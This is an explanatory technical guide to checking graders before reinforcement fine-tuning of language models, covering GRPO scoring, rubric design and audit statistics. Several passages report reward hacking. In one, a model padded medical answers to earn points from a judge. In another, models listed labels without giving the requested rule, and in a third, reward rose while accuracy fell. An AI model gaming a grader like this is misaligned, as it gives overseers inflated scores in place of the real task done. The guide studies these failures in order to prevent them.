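# Verifying graders before scaling reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

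## How reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model on a particular kind of task. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a short program, a second language model or a combination of the two. Its scores are the algorithm's only information about which answers are good, so if the grader accepts some kind of wrong answer, RFT trains the model to produce it.

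OpenAI offers the method to its customers under the name RFT. The company had it in development from December 2024 and later opened it to verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. The o4-mini in that title is a small reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers more often call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, traces that term to the published training recipe of the language model Tülu 3 and credits another model, DeepSeek-R1, with making the approach popular. The terms overlap, but RLVR takes its score from an automatic check, typically a comparison with an answer key or a run of unit tests (small programs that test whether code behaves as it should).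 Commercial RFT also allows a language model to grade answers and award partial credit.

### The training loop

One example is a puzzle in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide to the service on its Foundry platform. The model must replace the question marks in 1 ? 2 ? 3 ? 4 ? 5 ? 6 ? 7 ? 8 ? 9 = 100 with arithmetic signs so that the equation holds.

Training on this prompt begins when the policy, which is the model in its current state, writes several answers, say eight. The answers differ because the policy chooses each word partly by chance. Each answer is called a rollout, and the eight together form a group. The grader scores every rollout, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's mean. It then updates the policy to make rollouts that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The updated policy answers further prompts in the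 same way. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same cycle, which repeats through the dataset, often more than once, until the data run out or the customer stops the job.

The best-known public algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For a group of G answers with scores r₁ to r_G, it gives answer i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where m is the mean of the group's scores, s is their standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. For each answer the algorithm works out which small change to the model's weights would make that answer more probable, multiplies the change by the advantage, and applies the sum over all answers. Every word of an answer shares the same advantage, so the reasoning that came before a lucky result gets the same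 push as the result.

Suppose the grader accepts two of the eight puzzle answers, scoring them 1 and the other six 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

If the grader checks only that the left-hand side equals 100, it will accept one of the six wrong answers, 10 × 10 = 100, which ignores the digits in the puzzle. That answer's advantage then rises from −0.58 to +1.29, while the advantage of each of the two correct solutions falls from +1.73 to +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut as strongly as either correct solution.

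A grader can just as easily make the opposite error and reject a correct answer. Microsoft's example row lists one solution, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9, but 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9 also makes 100. If these are the two correct answers in the group, a grader that compares text with the listed solution rejects the second, and training makes that correct answer less likely.

| Verdicts on the eight answers (invented) | Mean score | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
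|---|---|---|---|
| Both right answers accepted, all six wrong ones rejected | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Both right answers and one wrong one accepted | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One right answer accepted, the other rejected | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

How strongly a wrong grade affects training depends on the other scores in the group. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong and the grader accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and it is the only answer reinforced. If the grader gives all eight the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. For this reason, OpenAI warns that RFT does not help a model that already scores at the very bottom or very top of the scale.

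Variants of GRPO calculate the advantage differently. Dr. GRPO, for instance, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the accepted answers in the first row of the table get +0.75 and the rejected ones get −0.25. The signs stay the same, so a wrong verdict still moves the model in the wrong direction, but by a different amount.

### What supervised fine-tuning does differently

Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, needs no grader. Its dataset pairs each prompt with a finished answer, and training raises the probability of that answer word by word. People can check these answers before training starts.

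An RFT dataset looks similar to a supervised fine-tuning dataset but is used differently. In an example from OpenAI, a fictional company called Copernicus wants a model to answer questions about its security policy. One row contains the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?", the verdict "yes" and a one-sentence explanation. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce that explanation, whereas in RFT it goes only to the grader, which uses it as a reference when scoring the model's own explanation.

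The model generates the answers that shape it during the training run, so nobody can proofread them in advance. These answers also far outnumber the rows in the dataset. For example, 500 prompts with eight rollouts each and three passes produce 12,000 answers (again, invented figures). A bad row in a supervised dataset trains the model on one bad answer, whereas a bad rule in a grader applies to every rollout that meets its condition, including kinds of answer that the rule's author never imagined.

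### Types of grader

OpenAI's *Graders* documents the common types of grader, and Microsoft's list is almost identical. The simplest is a string check, which returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. In the Copernicus example, a string check compares the model's verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") with the one in the dataset. This works because only three strings are possible. When a correct answer can be written in several ways, a strict match rejects versions that differ from the reference. OpenAI gives the example of a model that submits 1 when the reference has 1.0.

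A text similarity grader is less strict than an exact match. It measures how closely the answer resembles the reference, for instance by counting shared word sequences or by tolerating small differences in spelling. OpenAI uses one to check a person's name, where a typing error should not reduce the score to zero, and keeps the exact match for the e-mail address. Similarity is a risky measure of correctness in longer texts, since "the data is encrypted" and "the data is not encrypted" share nearly all their words.

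Code can test an answer instead of comparing it with a reference solution. On both companies' services, the customer writes a Python function that takes the answer and the dataset row and returns a number. For the arithmetic puzzle, the function could check that the digits 1 to 9 appear in order and then evaluate the expression. It would accept both solutions given above and reject 10 × 10. If the function crashes on an unexpected answer, OpenAI's service records a score of 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

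Grading open-ended text usually requires a language model, often called a judge. Its prompt contains the reference, the answer and a scale. The Copernicus judge uses a scale with five levels from 0 to 1, with examples. For a question about encryption in transit, which the company's policy does not mention, an answer that claims encryption both in transit and at rest earns 0.5 because it assumes something the policy does not support. A judge can detect unsupported assumptions that a string check would miss. However, Microsoft notes that model graders are nondeterministic, so the same answer may get different scores on different occasions.

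Finally, a weighted combination merges the scores of several graders into one. The formula for combining them deserves as much thought as the individual graders. The Copernicus grader averages the string check on the verdict and the judge's score for the explanation. A wrong verdict with a perfect explanation and a right verdict with a worthless explanation therefore both score 0.5, and training treats them as equally good. Multiplying the scores, which OpenAI's format also permits, would give both answers 0.

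OpenAI recommends smooth scores over pass-or-fail verdicts because they register gradual improvement, but the advantage formula can magnify small differences in score. Suppose a judge gives seven explanations 0.75 and the eighth 1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer in the group. Even if the difference in scores was arbitrary, the update reinforces the eighth answer just as strongly. Without the division, its advantage would be about 0.22.

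### Grading errors and reward hacking

A grader's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. In the puzzle group, the grader accepted one of six wrong answers and rejected one of two right answers, so its false positive rate is one in six and its false negative rate is one half. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives the Youden index, J, a single measure of how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. If a grader awards partial credit, someone has to choose the score at which an answer counts as accepted before these rates can be calculated.

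These definitions depend on what the designer counts as "right". Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning but the grader checks only the final result, a correct result reached through faulty steps is a false positive.

Reward hacking, or grader hacking, means earning a high score through a flaw in the grader instead of by doing the task. According to OpenAI, the symptom is that the trained model scores well with the model grader but badly with human experts. A grader written in code can also be hacked if it checks the wrong property. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which a model has to find the logical rule behind a set of labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. After training, models listed the labels one by one without giving the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

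A grader's good record in evaluation does not show that it is suitable for reinforcement fine-tuning, because evaluation applies the grader to answers that no process has selected for their effect on it. For example, a grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers would pass 20 out of 1,000. If two models being compared benefit about equally from these errors, their ranking stays the same, and the grader is still useful for evaluation.

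In training, those 20 answers get positive advantages. If they have nothing in common, their updates pull in unrelated directions and do limited harm. If they share a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as an opening phrase, each update makes that feature more common, later groups contain more of it, and the grader accepts a growing share of wrong answers. The 2% figure applies to the policy before training and becomes inaccurate as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi make the same point from theory. Their idealised analysis shows that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. The proof holds for any two-valued score, so success here means any answer the grader accepts, including false positives.

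A grader's error rates can also change without any hacking, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader that worked without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also wrongly rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These results come from different models, not from one model during training, and Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that nobody has yet directly measured how far a test on fixed answers understates the exploitable errors in a training run. Still, the results are reason enough to treat an error rate from an evaluation as a starting value.

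### Where such training is available

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, including RFT. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It also scheduled o4-mini, the only model it offered for RFT, and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that the shutdown took place on that date. As of mid-November, OpenAI still planned to stop its remaining customers from creating fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. That deadline probably matters little for RFT, since o4-mini has already been shut down.

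Microsoft Foundry runs its own RFT service on OpenAI's models. In May 2026 its guide listed o4-mini as generally available. At the end of that month, Microsoft (2026) moved GPT-5 from private preview to "gated" general availability, which restricts who can use it. Microsoft's retirement dates are worth checking before planning a project on either model, because OpenAI removes GPT-5 from its own interface on 11 December 2026.

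Amazon's reinforcement fine-tuning services mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, with custom code or a model judge as the grader. For SageMaker AI, another Amazon machine-learning service, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists models from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B up to gpt-oss-120b. A team with its own hardware can instead use open-source libraries such as TRL and verl, which implement GRPO.

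OpenAI's public documentation still describes the procedure in detail, from the layout of a dataset row to the wording of a judge's prompt. Much of it also applies to other services. Microsoft uses nearly the same grader specifications, and Bedrock has adopted fine-tuning interfaces compatible with OpenAI's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026).

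## Deciding whether the task can be graded and writing the grader

Some tasks are unsuitable for RFT however good the grader is. OpenAI warns against tasks on which experts disagree, tasks the model never gets right and tasks it can pass by guessing. A team can check for all three with a few dozen prompts before paying for training.

### Agreement between experts

If experts disagree about the right answer to a prompt, any score for that prompt is arbitrary. OpenAI's test is whether conscientious experts, working independently and with only the instructions and information the model gets, reach the same answer. A team can run this test by drawing about 50 prompts at random from the intended dataset, asking two or three experts to answer each without conferring, and counting the prompts on which they differ. The experts can then discuss their differences to find the cause, which determines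 the remedy.

The equal-information condition is easy to break. In the Copernicus example, the model should answer from the company's security policy, but OpenAI's sample rows contain only the question. The policy text is in the judge's prompt, which the model does not receive. An expert given only the row could not know whether Copernicus has a dedicated security team. OpenAI offers the rows as illustrations, but a real dataset should include the policy in every prompt.

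Experts who have the policy may still disagree. One question is about third-party security audits or penetration tests (simulated attacks) in the last 12 months. The reference verdict is "needs review", because the policy mentions only compliance with GDPR (the EU's privacy law) and SOC 2 (a security standard). An expert who knows that SOC 2 reports come from outside auditors could reasonably answer "yes". Adding an instruction to answer "yes" only if the policy says so outright would settle the disagreement. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task into clearer parts until the experts agree. A few prompts that remain in dispute are best left out, but if there are many, the task is not ready for RFT.

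### Success rate of the untrained model

Since a group with identical scores has no effect on training, the model has to succeed on some attempts at a prompt and fail on others. For a pass/fail grader, the share of useful groups follows from the success rate. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts an answer to a given prompt, and let the G answers in a group be independent. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The remaining groups are mixed and carry a learning signal:

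$$S = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Probability that an answer passes | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 2%, about 85 of every 100 groups of eight answers provide no training signal because all eight answers fail. Doubling the group size nearly doubles the share of groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, but it also doubles the number of answers in each group, so the number of these mixed groups per answer generated does not increase.

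The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using it on a dataset's average success rate can badly overstate the share of mixed groups. Suppose the model passes half the prompts 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time. Applied to the average of 50%, the formula gives 99% mixed groups, but the true share is 15%.

It is therefore better to measure the share directly by sampling eight answers to each prompt from the untrained model, grading them, by hand if necessary, and counting the prompts that have both passes and failures. Eight failures do not prove that the model can never solve a prompt, since a model with a 2% success rate would fail all eight times 85% of the time. A hundred failures out of a hundred are stronger evidence, because they would occur less than 5% of the time if the success rate were 3% or more.

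Someone should also read the answers that pass on the hardest prompts. If the model gets all of these prompts wrong and the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, 15% of groups will still contain both passing and failing answers, and training on each of those groups will reinforce a wrong answer.

An average of partial scores is even less informative. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, o4-mini has to name the most likely outcome of a medical case. The guide treats a starting score of about 0.6 as a strong sign that RFT can help. But that score is 85% text similarity and 15% exact match, so it does not show how many answers were right.

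If the model almost never succeeds, it may need easier prompts, more context or supervised fine-tuning first. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, then adding partial credit if the reward is still stuck at zero. If the model almost always succeeds, the easy prompts should be replaced with harder ones. When no harder ones exist, RFT has little left to improve.

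### Lucky guesses

A model that picks one of the three Copernicus verdicts at random is right one time in three. At p = 1/3, 96% of groups of eight are mixed, so the signal share is high even though only luck separates the accepted answers from the rejected ones. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning happened to precede a correct guess.

Guessing scores higher when the data is unbalanced. Suppose 70% of the reference verdicts were "yes". A model that always said "yes" would then score 70%. Useful baselines are the scores from random verdicts, from always giving the most common verdict, and from the untrained model with the policy removed from the prompt. If the model with the policy scores little better than these baselines, the grader is mostly measuring lucky guesses.

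OpenAI suggests balancing the labels or giving rare ones more weight, dividing classes into subclasses, or asking for a short open-ended answer. The explanation in the Copernicus task could serve the same purpose, because a model that guessed the right verdict would struggle to justify it. Whether it does depends on how the grader combines the verdict and the explanation.

### Combining the verdict and the explanation

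Because the Copernicus grader averages its two scores, a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation still earns 0.5. The judge's prompt includes neither the question nor the model's verdict, so the judge cannot detect when the verdict and explanation contradict each other.

The table applies this to the question about encryption in transit, where the right verdict is "needs review". The explanations and their scores come from OpenAI's rubric, shortened here, but the pairings with verdicts are invented. In the last column, an answer gets credit only if its verdict is right, because the score is verdict × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation).

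| Verdict | Explanation and its score | Average | Product | Verdict as precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs review | Encrypted at rest, transit needs a review (1.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| needs review | Encrypted in transit and at rest (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| needs review | Not encrypted in transit (0.0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | Encrypted at rest, transit needs a review (1.0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
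| yes | Encrypted in transit and at rest (0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are a wrong "yes", and seven explanations score 0.5 while one scores 1.0. Averaging the verdict and explanation scores gives seven answers 0.25 and one 0.5. After GRPO's standardisation, the answer with the best explanation has an advantage of +2.65, so training makes it more likely, including its "yes". With either of the other formulas, all eight answers score 0 and the group has no effect. The stricter formulas avoid rewarding wrong verdicts, but they lose the training signal on prompts where the model rarely reaches the right verdict.

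Multiplication and the precondition give different scores when the verdict is right but the judge gives the explanation a 0. Under multiplication, a lucky guess then earns nothing, but so does a good answer whose explanation the judge mistakenly scored 0. The precondition gives 0.5 in both cases. Since a wrong "yes" falsely assures a customer, multiplication seems the better choice for Copernicus, provided that the untrained model often gets the verdict right. Adding the question and the verdict to the judge's prompt would help under any formula.

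Unequal weights are a milder option. OpenAI's grader for names and e-mail addresses averages the two scores, so answers with the wrong address score between 0 and 0.5, those with the right address score between 0.5 and 1, and both can score exactly 0.5. With a weight of 0.6 on the address and 0.4 on the name, an answer with the wrong address would score at most 0.4 and one with the right address at least 0.6.

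Verma recommends making correctness a precondition once a model has learned to game a combined score, and mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The recommendation is based on one practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison of scoring formulas.

### Partial credit or pass/fail

OpenAI's preference for smooth scores makes sense because partial credit can separate answers that would all fail a strict test, so more groups of answers provide a training signal. Experiments from 2026 show that this extra signal does not always improve the final model.

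Code generation allows a clean comparison because the same unit tests can produce both kinds of score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models either on the share of tests passed or on a strict pass/fail score, with all other settings equal. In their main configuration, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. With GRPO, the final share of test problems that a single attempt solved was as follows:

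| Model | Partial credit | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.8% | 22.9% |

When each model had 16 attempts at a problem, pass/fail training came out ahead by about two points in every comparison.

To find out why, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which none of the sampled programs passed every test. They applied one update based on partial credit and found that it hardly raised the probability of a known correct program. According to a language model that classified the errors, in 57% of the problems the update favoured a program with an unsuitable approach and discouraged one that needed only a small repair. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, so it outscored a more promising program with a logical error.

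Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, identify a different weakness: easy tests outnumber hard ones. In 53% of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for the model, so progress on the hard tests barely changed the score. Their method gives less weight to tests that most programs pass and to tests that resemble many others in difficulty, and it adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite. In comparisons run by its own developers, this combination beat the alternatives, including pass/fail, by up to 8.83 percentage points. Li and colleagues also weighted tests by difficulty, but without the separate reward, and found no benefit. The extra reward may explain the difference, although the two studies differ in other ways.

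Partial credit worked better in a study closer to the Copernicus task. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a source document supports a claim and to supply evidence, reasoning and a diagnosis of any error. Training with a pass/fail score for the label produced no improvement in 350 steps. Training with a weighted sum of five components, with a small adjustment for confidence, raised the model's F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight) from 64.9 to 69.0.

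Yuan and colleagues blame the failure of pass/fail scoring on groups with nearly uniform scores. Their figures do not fit this explanation well. About 37% of the answers passed at the start, so if the prompts were similarly difficult, 97% of groups of eight would have contained both passes and failures. The improvement on their benchmark is real, but its cause is uncertain.

Their score also shows how partial credit can introduce new errors. A well-formed answer with the wrong label scores about 0.63, while the right label with poor reasoning scores only 0.28. Yet the reasoning component mostly checks form, such as whether an explanation has at least ten characters. The diagnosis component also favors reporting errors. A model gets 0.3 for this component if it wrongly reports an error in a supported claim, but 0 if it reports no error in an unsupported one. When both cases are equally likely,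 the expected score is therefore 0.65 for reporting an error and 0.5 for reporting none. The trained model did call too many claims unsupported, and Yuan and colleagues trace the bias to this component. The same calculation is worth doing for any partial-credit score before training.

On this evidence, partial credit helps most when complete success is rare or when parts of an answer are useful on their own. If pass/fail scoring already gives a mix of passes and failures within the group of answers to most prompts, partial credit adds little signal and creates more ways to earn undeserved points. Where partial credit is necessary, it should reward steps that a correct answer requires, with a clear bonus for getting everything right.

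### Writing a rubric for a model grader

A rubric is the set of instructions that a judge uses to score answers. In the medical example, OpenAI first tried the text-similarity grader, which produced smooth scores but no progress in training. It then switched to a judge that added up points from a rubric: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same disease family and 0.15 for partly matching words.

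The model learned to pad its answers. Where the reference was "aspirin", it might write "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin". Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 points with no gain in clinical accuracy. The task prompt required exactly one phrase, but the judge's prompt omitted this instruction, and the rubric had no penalty for extra material.

In the revised rubric, the judge assigns each answer to one of six levels, from the exact concept (1.00) to an unrelated answer (0), so an answer can no longer collect points under several headings. The level determines 90% of the score and spelling similarity the other 10%, except that unrelated answers always get 0. The model scored about 5 points higher after training. But the same judge supplied both the training reward and this result, and some padding remained.

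**Criteria.** A rubric's score levels should not overlap. The Copernicus rubric gives 0 to an answer that "hallucinates policy details" and 0.5 to one with "speculative statements". An invented claim that data is encrypted in transit fits both descriptions. Its score of 0.5 is twice that of "All data is protected with encryption", which is vague but less misleading.

A checklist avoids the overlap by asking the judge a yes-or-no question about each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a version with positive weights for desirable features and negative weights for faults:

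$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and v_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With invented weights, a checklist for the encryption question might award 5 points for saying that the policy does not mention encryption in transit, 3 for requesting a review and 2 for saying that stored data is encrypted. It might also deduct 6 points for any unsupported claim. The answer that claims both kinds of encryption would score (2 − 6) / 10 = −0.4. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a simpler checklist that averages the verdicts, so an answer that meets two of three requirements gets 2/3. Averaging preserves a learning signal but also rewards incomplete answers.

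OpenAI recommends giving the judge examples of great, fair and poor answers with their scores. Working out each score by hand can reveal examples that contradict the rules. The revised medical rubric deducts 0.05 if an answer omits a critical word such as "acute". Its example gives "pancreatitis" 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", but with the deduction the score should be 0.793. Elsewhere, the rubric lists "acute" as a harmless difference. It also requires the judge to calculate spelling similarity and a weighted sum, which code can do more reliably once the judge has chosen a level.

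**Output format.** A coarse scale produces ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the better of two attempts at a task. One averaged whole-number scores from 1 to 10; the other derived a continuous score from the probabilities a model assigned to the possible scores. With 16 repetitions, the continuous score was 2.1 percentage points more accurate and produced no ties. But a tie between equally good answers is harmless in GRPO, which can magnify small differences in score. A sensible scale has only as many levels as experts can distinguish consistently.

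**Unreadable answers.** OpenAI's service records 0 if the judge returns something other than a number. Many graders also give 0 to answers in the wrong format, which makes sense if the format is part of the task. When the SEVA training began, 28% of answers scored 0 because they were not valid JSON, a text format with named fields. By the end, all answers were valid. Unreadable answers should get the lowest score on the scale, which is not 0 if the scale allows negative scores. Otherwise, a garbled answer with 0 would beat the false encryption claim with −0.4.

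Format checks can reject correct answers too. The Copernicus format accepts any text as the verdict, but the string check is case-sensitive, so "yes" passes and "Yes" fails. Restricting the field to the three permitted values prevents this. Microsoft advises customers to write code graders that handle every error and always return a number. The graders should also log the reason for each 0, because wrong answers, unreadable answers and grader faults need different fixes.

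Before measuring the rubric's accuracy on a larger set of trusted labels, developers should try it on a few answers that experts have already ranked. The judge should put them in the same order as the experts did and give similar scores when it grades them again.

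## Measuring the grader against trusted labels

A grader can run without a fault and still give wrong scores. OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for its grader interface, lists two calls for trying out a grader. The "validate" call returns the grader's definition, and the "run" call grades one answer and returns the score, with flags for faults such as a crash in the Python code or an unreadable reply from a judge. Neither call can show whether the score is right. In one of OpenAI's examples, a similarity function returns a valid number when it compares "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair", although the two sentences make different claims.

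To find out how often a grader's scores are wrong, a team needs an audit set, a collection of answers with trusted labels. A trusted label is a verdict from a source more reliable than the grader, usually experts who agree with one another.

### Building the audit set

Most of the answers should come from the model the team intends to train, with the same instructions and sampling settings as in the training run, because the grader's error rate can differ on another model's answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based maths checker on answers from several models in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and found that it wrongly rejected more of the correct answers from the stronger models.

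If the model is rarely right, its own answers include too few correct ones to measure the grader's false negative rate, so experts should write more correct answers in varied wording. The model's answers may also lack the mistakes that matter most. Someone can create these by changing one thing in a correct answer. In the Copernicus task, that could mean switching the verdict, adding an unsupported claim about encryption or leaving out the request for a review.

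The results for these added answers belong in separate tables. They show which mistakes the grader can detect, but its error rates at the start of training can be estimated only from the model's own answers.

The prompts in the audit set must stay out of the training data. It also helps to split the set in two, because developers will want to correct the grader after seeing its errors. A grader adjusted to one half will look better on that half than it really is, so the reported rates should come from the other half.

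### Labelling the answers

Two people who know the task each label every answer as right or wrong. They go through the answers in random order, without seeing each other's labels, the grader's scores or where the answers came from. They then discuss the answers they labeled differently, and a third expert decides any they still disagree on. The team should keep the original labels, since agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how clear the task was.

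The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own proportion of each label. Suppose each labeller marks 10% of the answers correct. Chance agreement is then 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, and 94% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.67. If each marked half the answers correct, the same 94% would give a kappa of 0.88.

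Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), model auditors accepted most of a set of reasoning chains that had already passed another check, yet kappa was close to zero. The paper cautions that one cannot tell from these figures why the auditors disagreed or how well they judge proofs in general. In a hypothetical case where two auditors each reject five of 105 chains and no chain is rejected by both, they agree on 90% of the chains but kappa is −0.05. Raw counts are clearer. In the example with 94% agreement, the labellers would both call 70 of 1,000 answers right, and each would call another 30 right that the other called wrong.

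Even rare labelling errors can distort the results. If 100 of 1,000 answers are right and labels are wrong 2% of the time, 98 of the right answers would be labelled right, but so would 18 of the wrong ones. A flawless grader would reject those 18, so the audit would report a false negative rate of 18/116, or 15.5%, when the true rate is zero.

Rechecking every answer on which the grader and the label disagree will catch many labelling errors. On its own, this favours the grader, because nobody rechecks the answers that the grader and the labellers both got wrong. Also rechecking a random sample of the answers on which they agree reduces this bias.

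*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of a grader against trusted labels. The developers first calculated error rates from labels assigned when they created the test cases, and did not change those labels after seeing the grader's decisions. People then judged 200 cases blind, one presumably valid and one presumably invalid from each of 100 tasks, and settled their disagreements. Against these final labels, the grader accepted two of 100 invalid cases and rejected two of 100 valid ones. The four errors involved numerical tolerances and geometrically equivalent shapes, so the audit also showed which rules to improve.

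### Calculating the error rates

Once the labels are final, the team runs the grader on every answer and counts the results in a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented:

| Trusted label | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate is 45/900, or 5%, and the false negative rate is 10/100, or 10%. The Youden index is therefore

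$$J = 1 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.85$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often has a negative J. When errors are random, J also affects how fast the model learns, which a later section explains.

Both error rates look tolerable, but the grader accepts 135 answers and 45 of them are wrong. A third of the rewards therefore go to wrong answers. The reason is that wrong answers outnumber right ones by nine to one, so a small share of them is still a large number. If p is the share of right answers, f the false positive rate and n the false negative rate, then

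$$\text{wrong share of accepted answers} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-n)}$$

The next table applies the formula to the same grader and 1,000 answers from models of different ability.

| Right answers | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Overall accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% | 92.5% |
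| 90% | 810 | 5 | 0.6% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is highest where the rewards are worst. When nearly every answer is wrong, accuracy mostly measures how often the grader rejects wrong answers, which this grader does 95% of the time. A grader that rejected everything would be 90% accurate on the model that gets 10% of its answers right, but training with it would teach the model nothing.

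An audit set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can mislead in the same way. It gives valid error rates, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong would be 5% in the audit and 33% at the start of training. A team should therefore measure the two error rates, estimate how often the untrained model is right, and use all three in the formula. Repeating the calculation for the hardest prompts is also worthwhile, because a larger share of accepted answers will be wrong there than on average.

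### How many answers to label

A grader that makes no errors in a small audit may still have a substantial error rate. If it accepts none of N independent wrong answers, the highest false positive rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With 300 wrong answers the limit is about 1%, and with 60 it is about 5%. In the 1,000-answer example, a third of the rewards would go to wrong answers if the false positive rate were 5%, and finding no false positives among 60 wrong answers would not rule out a rate that high.

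When the audit does find errors, the uncertainty depends on the number of answers in the relevant row of the table. The 45 errors among 900 wrong answers give a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 7% for the false positive rate. The 10 errors among 100 right answers give roughly 5% to 18% for the false negative rate. In the audit of 200 scientific cases, two errors per 100 are consistent with true rates from 0.2% to 7%. The standard error of J combines both rows:

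$$SE(J) = \sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N_{\text{wrong}}} + \frac{n(1-n)}{N_{\text{right}}}}$$

For the example it is 0.031, which puts J between about 0.79 and 0.91. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 right answers, so labelling more wrong answers would hardly reduce it.

These formulas assume independent answers, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. *VeRA* (2026) generates new versions of maths problems and reports that experts found no errors in 209 of them. The paper calculates that the error rate is below 1.4% if the problems are independent. But the problems belonged to 149 families, each with a shared program that computes the answers. When the paper counts each family once, the limit rises to 2.0%.

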